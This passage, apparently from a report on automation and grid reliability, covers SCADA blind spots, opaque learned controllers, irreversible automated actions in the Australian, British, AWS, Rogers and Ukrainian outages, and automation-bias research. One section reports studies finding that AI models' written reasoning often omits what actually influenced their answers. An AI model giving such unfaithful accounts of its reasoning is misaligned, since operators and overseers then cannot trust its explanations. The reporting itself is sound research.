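Even working equipment misses a lot, because control rooms collect most measurements through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which polls substations and power plants every few seconds. During the Blue Cut fire, the local utility's system took about one sample every four seconds, so the chance that a sample would fall within a 42-millisecond fault was about 1%. NERC warns that the true loss of generation may have been larger than 1,178 MW for the same reason, and that SCADA may have missed other events. In South Australia, SCADA data showed 883 MW of wind generation just before the event, while high-speed monitors recorded 850 MW.

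The operator then sees the results but not the events that caused them. For example, a plant's output reads 80 MW in one sample and zero in the next whether the cause was a dip counter, a false frequency reading, high wind or a broken communication link.

### Why a learned controller contains no reason

With conventional equipment, there is a reason to find. Someone wrote the dip limit into the turbines' software, and AEMO could have looked it up if it had known to ask. Learned controllers such as the voltage-control agents tested on the Jiangsu and New England grids are different. In its simplest form, such a controller does this calculation:

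$$h = \sigma(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad a = W_2 h + b_2$$

Here $x$ is the list of measurements (voltages, power flows, generator outputs) and $a$ is the list of new settings. The tables of numbers $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ come from training, and $\sigma$ is a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Real networks repeat the first step several times.

Training adjusts the tables until the actions score well in a simulator, but the intermediate numbers in $h$ don't have to stand for anything an engineer would recognise, such as "the northern substation is short of reactive power". One number might rise when voltage is low in the north and also when load is heavy in the south. Engineers can print every number and repeat the calculation exactly, but this doesn't explain the action in the way that an engineer-written rule explains what a remedial action scheme did.

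Researchers at US national laboratories told Utility Dive some years ago that utilities were reluctant to use neural networks partly because the networks' decisions were hard to explain. Qiuhua Huang, whose group trained networks to respond to sudden voltage swings, said researchers did not know exactly how a network selects from its inputs and reaches a decision. Kibaek Kim of Argonne National Laboratory expected researchers to understand this eventually but couldn't say when. Researchers have since learned to trace parts of the calculation in some networks, but they are still far from giving operators an explanation they could use during an emergency.

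Kim also warned that an algorithm might encounter an unknown situation and respond incorrectly. This can happen because training adjusts the network to improve its average score. If one state of the grid appears once among 10,000 training cases, even a disastrous action there barely changes the average, so training does little to correct it. For a state that never appears, the network still produces an action, using weights fitted to other states. That action may be good (the New England agent handled ten outages that were missing from its training), but the output does not show how much training the network had on that state.

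A controller trained in a simulator also misses what the simulator leaves out. If someone had trained a controller for South Australia in 2016 on the models AEMO then had, it could not have learned to prepare for turbines shutting down after repeated voltage dips, because the turbines in those models stayed connected however many dips occurred. The controller would probably still have scored well in testing if the test cases came from the same models.

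Changes over time, which engineers usually call drift, also make an automated system's actions harder to explain. The grid may change while the controller stays the same. When a new solar plant connects or a transformer moves to another substation, a correction that used to work can push the voltage too far. Engineers may then retrain the controller, which may cause it to respond to the same grid measurements with a different action. Operators who had learned from experience what the old version tended to do must then learn how the new one behaves.

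### Reasons given by language models

An operator can ask a language model to explain its advice, but the explanation may not give the actual reason. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe a pilot at the California Independent System Operator that uses a language model to help manage requests for planned maintenance. They expect it to speed up the checking of requests and help operators make decisions. Suppose such a model advises against taking a line out of service on Tuesday, and its stated reason is that a parallel line will be out that day. The operator can check whether the parallel line will be out. But the model may have advised against the request for another reason, such as wording that resembled requests staff had rejected in the past.

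The model produces its explanation the same way it produces its answer, by repeatedly adding a piece of text that is likely to follow what came before. An explanation written after the answer can't have caused it. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can influence the answer, but it may still leave out something important.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether AI models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had very probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek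 R1's in about 39%.

Another Anthropic paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), compared a model's explanation with its internal calculation. The model added 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

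Both papers tested models that are now old, and the planted hints were artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a control-room assistant would give a false reason. The papers do show that a fluent, sensible reason can be false even when the answer is right. An operator can learn more by changing the supposed cause and asking again. If the model still advises against the request after the parallel line's outage is moved to Thursday, the outage wasn't the whole reason.

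### When devices react to each other

The dip counters explain why South Australia's wind farms shut down, but they don't explain the blackout. That took several other devices.

At 16:18:13 a fault occurred on the line between Davenport and Mt Lock. Protection opened the line and then automatically reclosed it, because most faults on overhead lines clear by themselves. This one hadn't, so the voltage dipped again. It was the sixth dip, and three wind farms had a limit of five. Without the reclosing attempt there would have been only five dips, and those wind farms would presumably have stayed connected. It is less clear whether the grid would then have survived, since the five wind farms with a limit of two had already lost most of their output.

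Power from neighbouring Victoria made up for the missing generation and overloaded the main link between the two states. About 0.7 seconds after the last wind farm cut its output, an automatic scheme disconnected the link, cutting off about 900 MW. The load-shedding relays needed 150 to 250 milliseconds to operate, and frequency fell from 49 Hz to below 47 Hz before they could disconnect enough customers.

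The recloser, the dip counters and the scheme on the link all operated as set, and each had a reasonable purpose. An investigator could understand each one separately and still not foresee the blackout. Because they have different owners and manufacturers, probably nobody has all the settings either. *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, recommends that energy companies tell the regulator in good faith when they intend to deploy AI. The regulator would then at least know which systems might interact.

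RAND researchers have also tried to simulate what happens when AI spreads through a grid. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted a game-theory model by Wang and colleagues from 2020. The players are generators, which choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which choose how much to consume for their customers. Each player's payoff depends on its own costs or benefits and on a large penalty for any mismatch between production and consumption. In each round the model picks one player at random and lets it choose again, unless a simulated communication failure has cut it off. It selects action $a$ with probability

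$$Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{T u(a')}}$$

where $u(a)$ is the payoff and $T$ sets how strongly the player favours the best option. Worse options always keep some chance.

The researchers gave some players one of four "AI" advantages. These players could consider every possible action while the others considered only actions close to their current one, got more turns, suffered half as many communication failures, or had a higher $T$. For each advantage, the researchers tried one, three, six, ten and twelve AI-enabled players of each type, as well as six of only one type. They ran every setting 50 times for 1,000 rounds and tracked a score for the welfare of the whole system.

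Problems arose only when players could choose from the full range of actions. With one or three AI-enabled players of each type, the average final score was about −15,000 or −16,000, close to the best possible value near zero. With more of them, the system improved faster at first, but a growing number of runs then fell towards a stable and much worse score of about −4.5 million. A player with the full range of actions occasionally made a very bad choice, and the players that came next often couldn't compensate for it. When the researchers limited all players to small changes, the score settled at about −970,000, still far from the best possible value.

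In a public article, RAND describes the finding as operators without AI having "struggled to make sense" of the AI-enabled operators' unexpected moves, but the model doesn't include any such struggle. Its players don't try to understand each other, and the AI-enabled ones use the same formula as the rest with a longer list of options. The simulations are about large mistakes that others can't correct, which is a real concern but a different one from opacity.

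The result is also hard to read as a warning about AI because, in the original model, every player could already consider every action. When Tapia and colleagues first ran their version without any AI, many runs fell to the same bad outcome. Adding AI-enabled players mostly moved the model back towards its starting point. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't fully reproduce the results of Wang and colleagues, that they tested only one algorithm, and that the model has no overloaded lines or cascading failures. RAND released the study as a working paper to invite informal review. The South Australian case, which involved no AI, is much better evidence that interacting automation can surprise operators.

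### Explaining during the event and afterwards

During an emergency, an operator can often manage with a small part of the explanation. Five days after the South Australian blackout, AEMO began to treat the simultaneous loss of several wind farms as a realistic event. It limited their output until the owners had raised the number of voltage dips the turbines would ride through. AEMO did not yet have the full explanation. Its preliminary report put the lost wind generation at 315 MW, and high-speed recordings later showed that it was 456 MW. But knowing that these wind farms might all disconnect after repeated faults was enough for AEMO to run the grid more safely.

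Operators could not have learned even that much during the event. The first large group of turbines shut down at 16:18:08.8, and the state had lost power by 16:18:16. In slower emergencies, it helps operators to know which automated system has just acted, whether the measurements it acted on were real, and whether it is likely to act again.

Investigators have to identify the mechanism behind an event correctly, because someone will change equipment based on their findings. After the Blue Cut fire, investigators gathered data from 26 solar developments with inverters from 10 manufacturers, according to NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018). The decisive evidence came from fault recorders in transmission substations, which had captured the voltage waveform. Manufacturers played these recordings back into their inverters, and one inverter model calculated a frequency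 far below the true one, an error that SCADA data could not have shown. Its manufacturer then agreed to make its inverters wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency.

The records that investigators need depend on what made the action hard to explain:

| Difficulty | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Unknown settings | Settings and software version at the time, the cause recorded for each trip, and internal values such as dip counts or calculated frequency |
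| Missing measurements | High-speed waveforms, accurate times, and periods when alarms or communications were down |
| Learned controller | The exact inputs after any filtering, the model version, any random numbers used, the proposed action and the action that reached the equipment |
| Language model | The full prompt, any documents or tool results added to it, the model version and sampling settings, and the complete answer |
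| Interaction | The records of every owner involved, on a common clock, with the state of the grid before the event |

When a system advises an operator, its log should also record what the operator saw and whether they accepted, changed or rejected the advice. Otherwise investigators can't tell the system's mistakes from the operator's. The law may require companies to keep some of these records.

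One version of the Jiangsu agent chose its actions partly at random, so the same snapshot of the grid could lead to different actions. Without a record of the random numbers it used, investigators could only say how likely a given action had been.

If the records are complete, investigators can rerun a learned controller with its original inputs, which they cannot do with a person. They can then change one measurement at a time and see when the action changes. The Jiangsu agent needed less than 20 milliseconds per decision, so thousands of trials would take about a minute. These trials show which measurements the action depended on, though a single faulty sensor is easier to find this way than a pattern across hundreds of measurements.

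### Can people explain their own decisions?

Experienced operators can't fully explain their decisions either. If they work as Gary Klein describes, by matching a situation to one they already know, much of the matching happens without deliberate thought. People also give false reasons with confidence. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right but explained their choice by its quality, and nobody mentioned its position, much as the language models left out the hint.

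Nobody expects a complete causal account from a shift supervisor, so it would be unfair to demand one from a machine. But NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in system operation notes that an operator can question a human colleague. Questioning helps even when the colleague doesn't know the true cause of their own decision, because it brings out information that others can check. A colleague who wants to disconnect a line can say which alarm worried them, what they expect to happen next and what would change their mind. They may also realise while answering that they misread a display.

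An operator can't question a network that outputs only generator settings the way they would question a colleague. Rerunning it with different inputs is a partial substitute, but this takes an engineer and a suitable tool. A language model can answer follow-up questions, and the operator can check some of its answers, such as whether another line is out of service. Its account of its own reasoning deserves less trust. Over years of shared shifts, operators also learn whose hunches tend to be right and in what situations, but an update can make similar experience with a model outdated overnight.

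NERC's reply works only when there is time for a conversation. Nobody could have questioned a colleague or a machine in the seven seconds it took South Australia's wind farms to shut down. For automation that fast, operators need to question the engineers who set it up before the plant connects to the grid. AEMO relied on computer models from the wind farms' owners, and those models left out the setting it most needed to ask about.

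## Why can some automated actions not be reversed?

Operators can't always undo an automated action, even when they know exactly what the system did. On Friday 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line in Cambridgeshire, and Britain lost at least 2,000 MW of generation almost at once. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and automatic load shedding disconnected over a million customers. All of them had power again within 45 minutes, according to E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by a committee of government, regulator and energy companies. But rail delays lasted until Sunday. Software had shut down some trains during the frequency dip, and most of them couldn't move again until a technician arrived with a laptop.

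### Three degrees of reversibility

An operator can undo some actions completely. If a tap changer moves one step too far, moving it back restores the earlier voltage. With other actions, the operator can only compensate for the effects. When a generator trips, for example, other plants produce more until it returns, which keeps customers supplied but costs money and uses up reserves. A few actions are final. If an action burns out a transformer, the owner has to replace it, which can take more than a year because manufacturers build large transformers to order.

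One action can have effects of all three kinds. After load shedding, closing the breaker reverses the disconnection, but a factory that lost a batch of product can at best be compensated, and the harm to someone who depends on electrical medical equipment at home may be permanent. Delay also makes an action harder to reverse, since a district is in a different state after four hours without power than after two minutes.

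When a relay trips a line, it interrupts some supply, which operators can usually restore, to prevent equipment damage that they can't reverse. Protection engineers therefore accept some unnecessary trips. An operator who blocks or reverses a trip may be risking permanent damage to avoid a temporary loss of supply.

### Restarting plants and reconnecting customers

Little Barford, a 740 MW gas-fired station, was one of the plants that shut down on 9 August 2019. It has two gas turbines, whose exhaust heat makes steam for a third turbine. The steam turbine tripped because two readings of its shaft speed did not match. Steam pressure then built up in the pipes until one gas turbine tripped, and the plant's staff shut down the other by hand. The whole shutdown took about a minute and a half.

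Restarting a plant takes much longer than tripping it. The crew has to find out why it tripped, and a large steam turbine has to warm up slowly, often over hours, because its shaft and casing expand at different rates. Some nuclear reactors can't restart for a day or more, because xenon builds up after a shutdown and absorbs the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction.

Reconnecting customers can also be harder than disconnecting them. Thermostats switch heaters, refrigerators and air conditioners on and off at different times in different homes. If $N$ heaters each draw power $P$ and run for a fraction $d$ of the time, they normally draw $NPd$ in total. After a long winter outage every home is cold, so all the heaters come on together and draw $NP$, which is $1/d$ times as much. Ten thousand 2 kW heaters that usually run a third of the time normally draw about 6.7 MW, but 20 MW after a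 long outage. This extra demand, called cold load pickup, fades as the homes warm up and the heaters go back to running at different times.

Demand doesn't always come back higher, though. Basler, which makes protection relays, cautions in a technical paper that load after a long interruption may be above or below its earlier level, and that it is difficult to generalise. Load may be lower if, for instance, a factory needs a day to restart its machines. The operator doesn't know exactly how much load a breaker will bring back until it closes.

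An unexpected 13 MW hardly matters on a large grid, but it can matter on a small part of a grid that operators are rebuilding. Suppose the rotors in that part of a 50 Hz grid store only 2,000 MW·s of energy. Connecting 20 MW of demand makes the frequency fall at first by 50 × 20 / (2 × 2,000), or 0.25 Hz per second, about as fast as when a grid with a hundred times the stored energy loses a large power station. Operators therefore reconnect customers in small blocks and let the frequency recover in between. PJM's *System Restoration* (2025), a course from the company that runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, teaches load pickup and frequency control together.

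Grids are this small at the beginning of a black start, when operators restart a grid after total collapse. Most power stations need electricity to run their pumps, fans and control systems before they can generate any. Black-start plants can start without the grid or keep running when cut off from it, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Federal study finds grid operators have sufficient blackstart resources*.

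Operators first open breakers so that the black-start plant won't have to supply the whole network at once. The plant, often a hydroelectric station or a small gas turbine, then energises a line to a larger power station, which uses that power to start up. Operators connect some customers at each stage, because generators need load to run steadily and lines with almost no load push the voltage up. Other plants form their own islands of supply in the same way. Operators join two islands only when their frequencies, voltages and phases match closely. They can't skip steps, because each one provides the power or stability that the next one needs.

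Restoration also takes longer if the control room's software has failed. FERC and NERC (2017), the US federal energy regulator and the reliability body, reviewed grid companies' preparations, rather than a real collapse, to see whether the companies could carry out their restoration plans without SCADA or an energy management system. They concluded that all the companies in the study could, but more slowly, especially in the later stages and in steps that need a lot of coordination. Operators would do much of the coordination by voice, and PJM's restoration manual, *Manual 36* (2026), includes a conference-call protocol and a guide to drills.

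### Equipment that someone has to reconnect by hand

Sometimes grid operators can't reconnect a load because they don't control the switch. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia. Automatic reclosing tried to restore the line three times at each end. Because the fault was still there, the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, for at most 66 milliseconds each time. About 1,500 MW of data-centre load disconnected from the grid, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

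Data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over when the voltage dips, and diesel generators for longer interruptions. Most battery systems switch back to the grid automatically once the voltage recovers, but systems that combine a flywheel with a diesel engine usually need someone to switch them back. Some data centres also count voltage dips, as the South Australian wind turbines did. After a set number, typically three within a minute, they stay on backup power until staff reconnect them. In Virginia, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand then left the grid and did not return for hours.

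The grid's operators removed capacitors from service to lower the voltage, but they could not reconnect the load themselves because the data centres' own equipment had disconnected it. They also may not have wanted all of it back at once, because 1,260 MW of load returning in one step has the same effect on frequency as a 1,260 MW power station tripping. NERC found no significant problems with reconnection in this case but warns that uncontrolled reconnection could cause problems in future.

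A larger event followed in Virginia on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 MW of data-centre load left the grid after a single line fault. PJM reports that losing the first 2,970 MW raised the voltage, which led more data centres to disconnect. PJM compensated by cutting generation and was back within its control limits in nine minutes, without restoring any of the lost load.

The British trains had a similar problem, but their manufacturer had deliberately made the shutdown hard to reverse. According to the Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020), 29 trains built by Siemens shut down within 0.2 seconds of the frequency falling below 49 Hz. The frequency stayed below that level for about 33 seconds. Drivers restarted seven of the trains with a battery reset. The other 22 needed a technician, but the operating company had only 18 technicians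 to send at first, and some trains were hard to reach.

These counts are uncertain. The conclusion of the regulator's report gives 30 locked trains, not 22, and slides by Bialek (2019) give 60 shutdowns, half of which needed a technician. In every version, drivers could restart some trains but not others.

The difference came from a software update that was only partly rolled out. With the older version, a driver could clear any shutdown with a battery reset. Siemens had realised that a driver who didn't know the cause might restore power to a dangerous electrical fault and make it worse. So in the newer version, certain conditions caused a permanent lock-out that only a technician could clear, after analysing the cause.

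This was a sensible precaution against a fault inside one train, but Siemens also applied it to low supply frequency, which affects every train on the network at once. National Grid ESO, which then ran the British grid, wrote that the trains' protection had not operated as expected, although the software had done what Siemens programmed it to do. Siemens later accepted that a temporary frequency drop should not cause a permanent lock-out. In its original design, the trains would have restarted automatically once the frequency rose above 49.5 Hz.

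### Software that deletes what it needs for recovery

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing and data storage to other companies. Its October 2025 outage began with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Computers find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a service's name into numerical addresses. AWS updates DynamoDB's DNS records automatically because there are hundreds of thousands of them and the machines behind them change constantly.

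One program, the Planner, regularly produces a new plan that lists the machines to which traffic should go. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They work independently so that the others can continue if one fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two of them produced a race condition, the same kind of timing error that silenced the alarms in Ohio in 2003:

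1. Enactor A picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the one in use, and began to apply it to one address after another. Unusual delays held it up.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. Enactor B picked up one of the newest plans and quickly applied it everywhere.
4. Enactor B then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. At the same time, Enactor A reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and that check was now out of date.
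6. Enactor B's clean-up found the old plan and deleted it, although it was now in use. This removed every address from the record.
7. With the active plan gone, no Enactor could apply another one.

Up to step 5, the system could have corrected itself, because a later plan would have overwritten the old one. The deletion left the records in a state that the automation could not repair.

The record became empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers traced the outage to DNS within 50 minutes, but they also had to repair some of their internal tools, which depended on DynamoDB. They restored the records by 2:25 a.m.

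That undid the original error but not its effects. The software that manages AWS's physical servers has to keep renewing a lease on each one, and many leases had expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failed attempt added work to the queue. Waiting doesn't help if a queue's entries expire before it can be cleared. Power grids face a similar problem in cold load pickup, where demand that built up during an outage threatens the recovery.

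AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this situation. Engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted some of the management machines at 4:14 a.m. The leases were back by 5:28 a.m., but a backlog of network settings then delayed newly started servers. Automatic health checks wrongly classified some of these servers as faulty and kept removing working equipment from service and putting it back. Engineers overrode this process at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic removal, which returned the working equipment to service. The main disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours after the records were correct again. AWS then disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them.

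### When the repair depends on the broken network

Unlike the engineers at AWS, many engineers at the Canadian telecoms company Rogers could not reach the system they had to repair. On 8 July 2022, more than 12 million customers lost mobile, internet or telephone service, and emergency calls failed too. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for Canada's telecoms regulator, traces the outage to a change that staff made to the network's distribution routers.

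Rogers staff mistakenly deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the central routers. The routers had no overload limit of their own and crashed within minutes. An automated decision had reduced the checks required before the change. Rogers had rated the whole seven-phase upgrade as high risk, but after the earlier phases succeeded, a risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating of the sixth phase, which included the deletion, to low. Staff therefore didn't need higher approval or a laboratory test.

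Putting a filter back is a simple change, but Rogers staff couldn't do it remotely because the management network they used to reach the routers ran over the network that had crashed. The operations centre had no backup connection from another company, so Rogers had to send people to the equipment. Staff also relied on Rogers phones, so the company sent them SIM cards from competitors. Without the routers' error logs, they needed about 14 hours to find the cause. Rogers had made several changes that night, so it wasn't clear which one to reverse. Services came back gradually, and the outage lasted until 7 a.m. the next day.

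On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened breakers at substations, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and deliberately cut the control path to the substations by corrupting the software in devices that carried commands there. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, assesses that this was an attempt to hinder efforts to restore power. The US government attributes the attack to Russia.

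At least 27 substations lost power in the attack, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. Operators could easily close the breakers again, but the damage to the communication devices was permanent, so control rooms could not have sent commands through those devices even with working computers.

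Field staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual operation and closed the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS. However, the companies had not regained normal control, and they were still operating under constraints two months later.

### What if there is no manual switch?

The Ukrainian recovery worked because the substations still had breakers that people could close locally and the companies had staff who knew how to do it. SANS warns that utilities with more automation may not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way.

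Having some crews is not enough if there are too many sites. If $S$ sites need a visit, $C$ crews are available and each visit takes a time $v$ including travel, the last site is back after about

$$T = \lceil S/C \rceil \times v$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With nine crews and one-hour visits, 27 substations take three hours. With three crews they take nine. Relays and breakers run on batteries when a substation loses its supply, often for something like eight hours, so the smaller team might reach some sites after the protection there has stopped working. On the British railway, 18 technicians for 22 trains meant that some would have had to make a second trip if the company had not found more people within the next hour.

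Crews must also continue operating the equipment after they have restored it. *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), from the North American Transmission Forum, an industry group, describes how the ability to sustain manual operation declines over time. It recommends that companies identify the skills they would need and train people in them. A company that has replaced its substation staff with remote control can't recruit experienced people during an outage.

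If equipment has no local control, operators may have to use a cruder one, such as disconnecting a whole neighbourhood to stop its solar inverters, which also cuts off the customers there. If a device accepts commands only through software and that software is corrupted, someone has to reprogram or replace the device. The outage then lasts until spares are found, so a breaker that a person could have closed by hand in a minute may stay open for days. Systems such as AWS's address records never had a physical switch, so manual fallback requires engineers who can still log in and know which records to write.

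### Design lessons and the effect of AI

Each case supports a different precaution. Most of the companies or investigators proposed something close to it afterwards.

| Case | Design lesson | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, 2024 | Agree beforehand how quickly large loads may return, and check how their dip counters interact with automatic reclosing | NERC advises grid operators to put reconnection rates into their agreements |
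| British trains, 2019 | Require a technician only for faults inside the train, and let it restart by itself after a disturbance from outside | Siemens was to change the software on all the affected trains |
| AWS, 2025 | Check that a plan is current at the moment of applying it, never delete the one in use, and rehearse recovery at full scale | AWS promised to fix the race condition and test the recovery of its server-management software |
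| Rogers, 2022 | Keep a way into the equipment that doesn't depend on the network under repair | Rogers built a separate management network and bought backup connections from other companies |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Keep breakers that people can operate locally, trained crews and spare communication devices | CISA advises plans that assume the control system is working against safe operation |

These precautions have drawbacks. Separate networks and idle spares are expensive, and an intruder on the site could use a local switch. The train example also shows that making a shutdown easy to reverse can be dangerous when the person reversing it doesn't know what caused it.

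The official accounts of all five cases describe conventional automation and mention no learned controller. AI could help operators plan the recovery steps, but it wouldn't remove the physical barriers. A turbine would still have to warm up at the same rate whatever tripped it, heaters would still come on together after an outage, and a black start would still have to follow its sequence.

Learned controllers would probably make the software barrier worse. Such a controller can change many settings at once, as one of the simulated voltage-control agents did. To undo this, an operator needs a record of every earlier setting, and restoring those settings may be wrong if the grid has changed since. Going back to an older version of the model affects only its future decisions. If many sites use the same model, the same error may occur at all of them at once, as it did on the trains with the same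 software.

An AI model that runs on a distant server is unavailable when the connection fails, which is when crews may need it most. If operators stop switching equipment themselves because the model does it well, fewer of them will be able to take over. But AI might shorten the search for an outage's cause by comparing recent configuration changes with error logs far faster than a person can. This might have saved Rogers many hours, although its staff had no logs to give a model early in the outage.

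## Why do operators fail to step in when they could?

In August 2003, FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio had working breakers and over an hour to act, but their alarms were silent and they saw no reason to intervene. Operators also fail to step in when the evidence of a problem is on their screens. Psychologists have studied such failures for decades, mostly in aircraft and process plants, and attribute many of them to how automation affects the people who supervise it.

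### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants. Designers automate because they see operators as unreliable, but operators still have to do the tasks that designers couldn't work out how to automate, monitor the automation, and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation weakens the abilities these jobs require, so a more advanced system can depend more on its operator while leaving that operator less prepared.

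Taking over requires skill that fades without use. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments. A novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent years only watching the plant may control it like a novice again, and can't easily tell whether a swing comes from a fault or from their own adjustments. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

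Operators also need a picture of what the plant is doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly takes over from automation has to make decisions without that preparation.

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950 as evidence that even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but somebody still has to notice when the alarms stop working, which nobody did in Ohio.

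Bainbridge calls monitoring a fast computer an "impossible task" because even an attentive operator can't check its decisions one by one in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, that judgement is a poor test of the computer.

Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. For example, a generator's voltage regulator may keep the voltage normal by making the generator supply more and more reactive power. Operators see a normal voltage until the generator reaches its limit, and then the voltage can fall quickly. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

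The paper makes an argument, and its picture of a bored operator doesn't fit every control room today. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a Swedish thesis based on interviews and a questionnaire, reports that a more volatile grid has shifted operators' work from monitoring to action. But people in the industry expect further automation to make the work more passive and failures harder to handle. The thesis records these expectations but does not measure performance, so it can't show how large the problem will be.

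### Losing track of the system

Situational awareness means perceiving what is happening in a system, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris tested how automation affects it. Students made choices in a car-navigation task, some alone and others with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions using written rules. Depending on the group, the program gave advice, acted once the student approved, acted unless the student objected, or decided everything. The program then failed, and the students had to continue without it.

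After the failure, students with low situational awareness took longer to decide. Students under full automation had perceived the information about as well as the others but understood it less well. The researchers' explanation is that people who only watch can see the numbers without thinking about what they mean, as they would if they had to choose. Students who kept some control over the decisions lost less awareness.

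*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a later experiment with a different task, found that the effects of automation depended on which part of the job the computer took over. Situational awareness was higher when the computer chose between the options, but people recovered less well from a failure if the computer had also been carrying out the actions.

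In 2014, Linda Onnasch led a meta-analysis of 18 such experiments. Her team ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation. They divided the work into four successive stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system ranked higher if it did more of the work at a given stage or took over later stages. The team then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. Tau is 1 if more automation always went with a higher score, −1 if it always went with a lower one, and around 0 if there was no consistent relation.

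| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. It was much stronger in six experiments that compared software that only gathered or analysed information with software that also selected an action. The correlation for performance after takeover was −0.90, but judging by the results listed for each experiment, only two of the six measured that performance. In NERC's terms, this would put the rise in risk between decision-making support and a co-pilot, well before software can operate a breaker, but two experiments are too few to locate the boundary.

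Only three of the 18 experiments used experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested expert operators in a full-scope simulator, a working copy of a nuclear plant's control room, and did not find the lumberjack effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study did not measure routine performance and may have been too small to detect the effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that experiments can predict performance in complex plants, because such plants differ in kind from simple systems.

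Students can sometimes stand in for expert operators in experiments. *Novices as models of expert operators*, which reports work at a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission test facility, found that they can help identify safety concerns related to workload. They are less suitable for studying how operators diagnose rare faults, because experts know far more about the plant. On the other hand, experts may have worked with reliable automation for years, and a short laboratory experiment can't reproduce that experience. The size of the effect in real control rooms is therefore uncertain.

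### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka divide the resulting errors into omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite contrary evidence.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some worked with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted it.

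In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 professional pilots in a simulator. The pilots missed about 55% of the failures that the automation did not report. After a false engine-fire warning, nearly all of them shut the engine down, although other instruments showed nothing wrong. About two-thirds later remembered another sign of fire that had never appeared.

In later experiments by the same group, two-person crews made about as many errors as individuals. But students made fewer errors when they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

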